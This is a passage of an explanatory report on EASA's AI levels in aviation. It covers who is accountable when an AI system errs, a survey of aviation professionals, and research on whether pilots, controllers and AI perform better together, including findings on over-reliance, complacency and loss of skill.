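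So the choice between cooperation and collaboration changes little in the first two rows of the table, but it matters for the pilot personally. Under the collaborative arrangement, a prosecutor or an employer would have to explain why the pilot should have distrusted a change of speed that the system was entitled to make. A captain still has a duty to monitor the flight when a task belongs to someone else, so they might answer that 170 knots was obviously too slow for that aircraft, whoever chose it.

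Small changes to the facts could matter more than the AI level. If the warning had sounded for 40 seconds while the pilot did nothing, the pilot would look negligent in both versions. If the pilot had pushed the throttles forward at once and the system had kept the airbrakes out, most of the blame would move to the manufacturer.

To tell whether a system was failing at its task or carrying out a bad decision, investigators need to know its goal at the time and who held which task. They could not learn this from a log of throttle positions alone. EASA's guidance in Issue 02 includes data recording to support accident investigation. For a collaborating system, a useful recording would have to include every change in how tasks were allocated.

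### What aviation professionals told EASA

People who work in aviation do not share EASA's view that the end user should remain accountable, at least in the one case where the agency asked them. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports a three-week survey of 231 aviation professionals that closed in January 2024. EASA published the results in September 2025. Respondents rated eight hypothetical uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7.

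One scenario is set in a German air traffic control centre in 2035. A "Digital Executive" controller detects conflicts between aircraft, resolves them automatically and speaks to the crews. A human planner coordinates traffic into and out of the sector and works with the AI towards a common goal. The AI then fails, and two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, without further consequences. EASA asked who should be responsible and who should be accountable.

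| | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Human planner | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| Air navigation service provider | 34.2% | 39.0% |
| Manufacturer of the AI system | 14.7% | 15.2% |
| Designer of the AI system | 22.9% | 13.0% |
| Approval or oversight authority | 15.6% | 27.3% |

The human planner came last on both questions. Respondents could choose only one answer, which affects the rest of the ranking. The manufacturer and the designer together got 38% for responsibility, slightly more than the service provider. Several people wrote that the parties should share accountability. All but four of the 231 respondents wanted regulation to settle the matter.

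The scenario is an imperfect test of EASA's claim about Level 2. Its common goal and automatic decisions resemble collaboration, but the description doesn't say that the planner supervises the AI or can override it. Respondents were also told that the AI had caused the event. A respondent could reasonably excuse this planner and still hold a Level 2B pilot accountable for failing to intervene. The survey also predates the final version of Issue 02, so it could not use that paper's definitions.

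Acceptance was lukewarm across the survey. EASA (2025) gave the average acceptance as 4.4 out of 7, but in Berlenga's report 4.4 is the average of all three ratings, and acceptance alone scored 4.34. The agency also said about two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, whereas the report's count is 171 of 231, or 74%. The control-centre scenario did better than most, with 58% accepting and 20% rejecting it. A system that could take over and start a go-around by itself had a mean acceptance of 4.27.

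People who rejected the control-centre scenario most often cited the need for human oversight, and many also wanted clarity about who was responsible. One feared that "any mistakes made by the automation would be made mine". The respondents had a link to AI, many were reached through EASA's own AI community, and more than three-quarters were senior staff, so their views may not represent those of ordinary line pilots and controllers. Berlenga writes that responsibility and accountability need further consideration in Issue 03 of the concept paper.

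## Whether people and AI perform better together

EASA's AI levels describe how a person and a system share work, but they don't require the pair to do better than either would alone. In experiments outside aviation, people usually perform better with AI than without it, but on average the pair does worse than the better of the two working alone. Aviation researchers have rarely measured the performance of the person, the AI and the pair, and no published experiment appears to compare cooperation (Level 2A) with collaboration (Level 2B). In the experiments below, a "team" is any person and AI system working together, and most of these teams would rank below Level 2.

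### Two ways to score a team

Let H be the person's score alone, A the AI system's score alone and T the team's score. Researchers then compare them in two ways:

augmentation = T − H

complementarity = T − max(H, A)

Augmentation is positive when the AI system helped the person, and complementarity, which some researchers call synergy, is positive when the team outperformed both the person alone and the AI system alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines complementarity as a yes-or-no property of one interaction, measured on one task and one set of data. A controller and a tool could therefore show complementarity in detecting conflicts between aircraft but not in resolving them.

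*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives two examples from a single research project. Participants saw an AI prediction before making the final choice, about whether hotel reviews were fake in the first example and about the species of birds in photographs in the second.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation | Complementarity |
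|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

On the reviews, people working with the AI system were more accurate than people alone, but their 69% fell short of the 73% they would have reached by accepting every prediction. A review is either fake or genuine, so overriding the system either corrects an error or introduces one. If participants overrode it on 20 reviews out of 100, for example, they must have corrected 8 errors and introduced 12 to end up at 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system, which would explain why people and AI did so well together on the birds.

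A team's potential gain also depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If the person and the AI system made errors independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the reviews (1 − 0.45 × 0.27), and a perfect judge of whom to believe could reach that score. If the person was right only on reviews that the AI system also got right, choosing between their answers could never beat 73%. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models this overlap as a correlation between human and machine errors. A pilot and a system that rely on the same faulty airspeed sensor would have highly correlated errors.

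Complementarity, where the team outperforms both the human alone and the AI alone, is not always the right standard for aviation. While the rules require a pilot, an airline cannot choose the AI system alone, so augmentation, where the team outperforms the human alone, may be the more practical measure. For a system meant to replace a co-pilot, the relevant comparison is with two human pilots. Rare disasters can also have little effect on an average score, so a team that performs slightly worse on routine flights could still be safer if it handles emergencies better.

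### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together performed. They used Hedges' g to compare results across tasks with different scoring. It divides the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of scores (the standard deviation) and corrects for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

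*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) is an update by the same researchers that covers only generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, judged whether they qualified and extracted the numbers.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 74 papers | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
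| Team against the person alone | g = +0.64 | g = +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 puts the average team above about 70% of people working alone. Teams' losses against the better of the person or the AI alone are smaller than this gain, but the 95% confidence interval excludes zero in both analyses (−0.39 to −0.07 and −0.52 to −0.18). Because these intervals overlap, the figures don't show that teams have become worse.

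The update's figure for complementarity rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, because the rest came without a score for the AI system alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20. Comparing a team with the better of two measured scores also sets the standard slightly too high in small experiments, because chance sometimes decides which score is higher. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments must have used models that are now well behind the best.

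The results also vary widely between experiments. In the 2024 analysis, teaming had a negative effect on decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). It had a positive effect on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), although that gain could be due to chance. Most of what EASA describes at Level 2 involves decisions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among its experiments from 2022 and 2023.

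In the 2024 results, the relative ability of the person and the AI system mattered most. Teams beat both members when the person was better alone (g = +0.46) and fell short of the AI system when it was better alone (g = −0.54). The update supports only part of this. Generative AI helped people a great deal when it was the stronger of the two, but there was no comparable gain when the person was stronger. This weakens the case that experts will reliably benefit from working with a weaker AI system. If AI systems keep improving, they will also outperform people on more tasks, and those are the tasks where the person's contribution is hardest to preserve.

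### When teams do beat both members

People and recent AI models can still perform better together than either does alone. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants managed stock with a conventional planning algorithm, which they used either directly or through a language model. Teams of a person, the language model and the algorithm scored 0.534 on average, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of the two partial arrangements. The "human-only" participants already had the algorithm's help, so the experiment shows what a language model added for people who had good conventional tools. An airline pilot with an autopilot and a flight management computer is in a similar position.

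People may also need a chance to learn when the machine is wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical experiment, participants worked through 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten of the papers included any feedback.

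When the AI system gave explanations but participants got no feedback, human-AI teams performed clearly worse than the better of the two members alone (g = −0.31). When participants also got feedback, teams tended to outperform both members (g = +0.30), though the interval around that estimate runs from −0.18 to +0.48. A plausible reason for the difference is that people cannot tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one until they see the outcomes. No experiment in the set varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the experiments could be responsible.

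People in aviation get clear feedback on some decisions but not others. A controller who turns an aircraft sees within minutes whether the turn worked, but a captain who diverts to one airport never finds out how diverting to another would have gone. Simulator training could show the outcomes of both choices.

### Pilots choosing where to land

The most informative cockpit experiment tested advice on diversions. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots from German airlines in a simulated Airbus A320, with eight pilots on each of four versions of a decision aid:

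- a plain table of nearby airports, with no AI support;
- recommendations of up to three airports once an emergency began;
- continuous hints, which coloured possible problems at airports throughout the flight but never recommended one;
- continuous hints followed by recommendations.

The recommendations came from a formula that the researchers tuned by hand as a stand-in for a learned model. The pilot made every decision, so a real system of this kind would be Level 1.

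In the first scenario, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva. Almost everyone chose Paris Charles de Gaulle, with or without the aid. Compared with pilots who had the plain table, those with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner, those with hints 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner.

In the third scenario, Hamburg airport closed because of a power cut, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. The system had no information about other aircraft heading to Hanover and using up its capacity. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering this traffic.

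| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

By this measure, the pilots with recommendations did far worse than the pilots alone, so augmentation was negative. They still did better than the formula alone, which would have failed every time. However, the researchers designed the scenario to produce an error, so the study does not measure how often advice would mislead pilots in service. The groups were also very small. Only the difference between recommendations and the plain table was statistically significant, and the true increase in risk could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

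Even the hints influenced pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although Berlin was a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots with the plain table hardly mentioned the wet runway, while several with hints said it was harmless but still found the colour hard to ignore. A Level 2 system that had to explain its choices could bias a pilot in the same way, even if it left the decision open.

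Two of the three pilots who ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options considered the traffic. This suggests that the system should hold back its choice until the pilot has made one, a simple safeguard that some participants proposed themselves. EASA's idea of having a person and a system work separately and then compare solutions has the same advantage, provided the pilot has time to work out a solution.

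### Controllers and their digital colleagues

Earlier research on conflict resolution found that controllers can also reject good advice. In a simulation reported in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), 16 controllers received solutions to traffic conflicts that they believed came from a machine. Some were replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and others came from colleagues who had solved the same conflict differently. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often but still rejected about a quarter of them, which suggests that they would reject some advice even from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they do.

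To judge whether people and AI perform better together, researchers also need to know how well AI controls traffic alone. NATS, the main British air traffic provider, and its research partners have begun to measure this using NATS's course for new trainees. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) gave two software agents three half-hour exercises each, and instructors graded the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination.

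In January 2025 an agent called Hawk, which follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, failed in all four areas. By August a revised version passed in every area except safety. It kept the aircraft apart throughout, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six occasions when it had not ensured separation. Trainees learn to issue instructions that keep aircraft apart even if nobody intervenes again, so avoiding a loss of separation is not enough. An experiment that counted only losses of separation would have recorded none of these errors.

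Neither agent used a learned model, and AI has advanced quickly since August 2025, so these grades do not show the limit of what machines can do. The method is a more lasting contribution than the grades, because it let instructors assess people, machines and teams on the same exercises. Aerospace America reported a separate trial from the same research programme that used a fixed division of work by airspace. An AI agent controlled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. Live trials were due to follow in 2026.

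The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has gone further towards collaboration with DIRC, a digital controller that can take on tasks independently and coordinate with a human controller about who does what. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations the two together handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's current maximum.

This is the most striking performance figure from European research on the subject, but it is hard to interpret. The announcement omits the number of controllers and their error rates, and it compares the team with an official limit rather than with people alone or the machine alone. Two human controllers might also exceed the limit in a simulator, because authorities set such limits to leave a margin for bad days.

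DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* presents DIRC as a way for one person to run a sector, which normally takes two controllers. A related DLR study, *The Impact of Single Controller Operation Versus Dual-Operator Setups on Workload*, compared the two arrangements. Twelve controllers worked both alone with extra support tools and in pairs, at two levels of traffic. Their workload ratings did not differ significantly between the arrangements. When traffic rose by 10%, workload rose by an average of 14% in pairs and 10% for controllers working alone. With only twelve participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Even with a manageable workload, a controller working alone can miss a conflict that a colleague would have caught.

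### Cockpit assistants and the European projects

European research projects have built many assistants but published few measurements of performance. HAIKU, which ran from September 2022 to August 2025 according to TRIMIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, developed six assistants. One guides a startled pilot's attention to the right instruments, another works out a new route with the crew, and a third does routine work for a tower controller, who can veto its actions. Licensed pilots and controllers tried the prototypes in simulations. CORDIS's *Human AI teaming Knowledge and Understanding for aviation safety*, the EU's summary of the project up to February 2024, reports that a first round of validation had taken place but gives no scores.

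Part of the reason is that HAIKU was also developing methods. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* applied 165 design requirements to three of the prototypes to find out whether the requirements helped the designers, but this did not test the teams. The same paper places the critical threshold between Levels 2A and 2B, because a system that takes the initiative and negotiates differs from anything in today's cockpits. This argument is based on novelty, and measurements would be needed to show whether performance also changes at that threshold.

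SafeTeam worked on one assistant for en-route controllers and another that warns crews about unstable approaches, in which an aircraft's speed or path is wrong shortly before landing. CORDIS's *Safe Transition to Digital Assistants for Aviation* describes the project's first phase, which ended in December 2023. That phase produced definitions, design principles and plans to invite crews into a simulator.

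JARVIS has run a larger trial. In September and October 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew three phases of flight in a simulator, once with the JARVIS digital assistant and once without it. The researchers recorded eye movements, workload, situation awareness and strategic decisions. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* said the researchers were still evaluating the data. Having each pilot fly both ways removes differences in skill between groups, but the comparison can show only augmentation, because the assistant never flew alone. DARWIN, a Honeywell project on digital assistants that reduce workload, was on the programme of EASA's AI Days in August 2025, but the agency's report of the event includes no results from it.

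In another DLR project, 14 airline pilots tried a virtual co-pilot and a remote human co-pilot in a simulator. The project's leader said that both have great potential to reduce workload (*German Aerospace Center tests support systems for single- and two-pilot cockpits*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025), but a lower workload does not establish that a crew makes better decisions.

### Fixed and changing divisions of work

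Research on task allocation comes closest to comparing cooperation with collaboration. The meta-analyses give some support for dividing work between people and AI. In more than 95% of the teams in the 2024 analysis, the AI system gave input and a person made the final decision, so both worked on the same task. Only three experiments assigned the person and the machine separate subtasks in advance, as a Level 2A system does. Those teams did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = +0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to +0.87, so the result is close to uninformative.

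In the 2026 update, which has more data, having some division of labour was associated with better results on both measures. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such associations do not establish causation and that they did not correct for multiple comparisons. They also grouped fixed divisions of labour with those that could change during the task.

*Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) isolates the effect of shifting a task between automation and people better than most newer work. Participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation ran the engines. Everyone was poor at noticing when the automation failed. Halfway through, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In another group, only participants who had been monitoring badly did so. Both groups later noticed significantly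 more failures than participants whose engines stayed automated throughout.

Changing the division of work therefore helped the first group, even though the changes followed a timetable instead of responding to events. Designers could build such a timetable into a Level 2A system. The experiment supports giving people regular practice at an automated task more than it supports real-time negotiation.

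CODA, a European project that ended in February 2026, built a system that responds to the controller's state. The system tries to anticipate problems such as a peak in workload, then activates AI tools to take some of the load (Bonelli, 2026, *Human Machine Performance Envelope*). CODA's summary of its final trials reports improvements in workload, stress and fatigue, and positive comments from controllers on how the system allocated tasks. The project reached only the second of nine technology readiness levels, so the trials tested an early concept. To attribute the gains to the changing allocation, the researchers would also need a comparison group that used the same tools with a fixed allocation of tasks.

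*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) tested a language-model assistant that adjusted its guidance to measurements of pilots' mental state. Eight licensed pilots took part in a virtual-reality cockpit, and the study compared the assistant with a baseline and with guidance that changed at random. With the adaptive version, pilots spent more of their time in a good state for memory and perception and finished tasks sooner. The comparison with random changes suggests that the timing of the changes helped, and not just the variety. However, the assistant adapted only how it presented guidance and did not take over any of the pilot's tasks.

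None of these experiments tests EASA's categories directly. Level 2B differs from Level 2A in several ways, including that the system makes some decisions without approval and shares its picture of the situation. If a Level 2B team did better, researchers could not tell which difference was responsible unless they varied each one separately.

### Monitoring, effort and skill

Researchers studying automation identified most of the drawbacks long before machine learning was used in cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and to take over in difficult conditions, for which they get less and less practice.

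*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) found that participants who had other tasks to do noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant, but about four-fifths when it varied. People seem to stop checking a machine that behaves consistently, so a well-designed system's rare errors can be harder to catch. *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) found a similar effect among professional controllers. A conflict-detection aid improved their performance while it worked, but when it missed a conflict, they were less likely to catch it than when they had no aid.

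*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it selected actions rather than only analysing information. On EASA's scale, a system can start selecting actions well before it reaches Level 2B. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) did not find this pattern among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator. Training and teamwork may protect professionals from some of the effects seen in the laboratory, although professional pilots did follow the advice to land at Hanover.

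Working with a machine also takes effort. In the second scenario of the diversion experiment, a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic. Pilots who saw only recommendations took 82 seconds longer to decide than pilots who had also received hints during the flight, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that pilots without hints had to check the recommendation, while the others had already prepared a plan that the system then confirmed.

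Reallocating a task has the same kind of overhead. If a radio task takes a pilot 60 seconds, and handing it over takes 10, checking the result 20 and taking it back 10, the pilot saves 20 seconds. A misunderstanding that takes 30 seconds to clear up would turn that into a loss of 10 seconds. DLR had this problem with its earlier tools for single controllers, when the number of new tools added to the workload. Real-time reallocation is therefore most likely to save time when the task is long and the result is quick to check.

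Loss of skill is harder to study because it takes months or years. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and working out what to do when instruments failed. A collaborating AI system would take over some of that thinking.

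Newer evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomized, so other changes over the same months may explain the drop. Still, the result fits aviation professionals' worry, raised in EASA's ethics survey, that people will lose abilities they hand over to AI.

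Collaboration could slow this loss of skill or speed it up. A pilot who can redivide the work might fly by hand on a quiet day to stay in practice, or might hand the same unpopular task to the AI on every flight until they lose the skill. With a fixed division, an airline at least knows in advance which skills its pilots will stop using and can train them in those skills.

### What a direct test would need

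Much of this research belongs in simulators, because researchers can't cause engine failures on passenger flights to study how a team copes. Simulator studies are good at showing how a problem arises, such as when a red highlight draws a pilot away from a sound choice. They are much weaker evidence of how often it will arise on real flights, because pilots in an experiment expect something to go wrong and have little time to become complacent in a 90-minute session.

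Small samples add to the uncertainty. The 21 JARVIS pilots flew 63 phases with the assistant. If none of them had made a serious error, the true error rate could still have been almost 5% of phases. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of aircraft systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a rate too low for any simulator experiment to measure. Researchers would also need about 200 pilots in each group to distinguish teams that handle an emergency correctly 80% of the time from teams that do so 90% of the time, if each pilot faced the emergency once.

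A direct comparison of cooperation and collaboration would use the same AI system and the same flights. Some pilots would work with a fixed division of tasks, and others with one that they and the system could change. The system's authority to act without approval would stay the same. A third group would follow the changes that earlier crews had made, but on a preset schedule, to separate the benefit of changing tasks from the benefit of choosing when to change them. The researchers would also need scores for the AI system alone, a single pilot and a normal crew of two. Some flights would have to include a long, uneventful period before anything failed.
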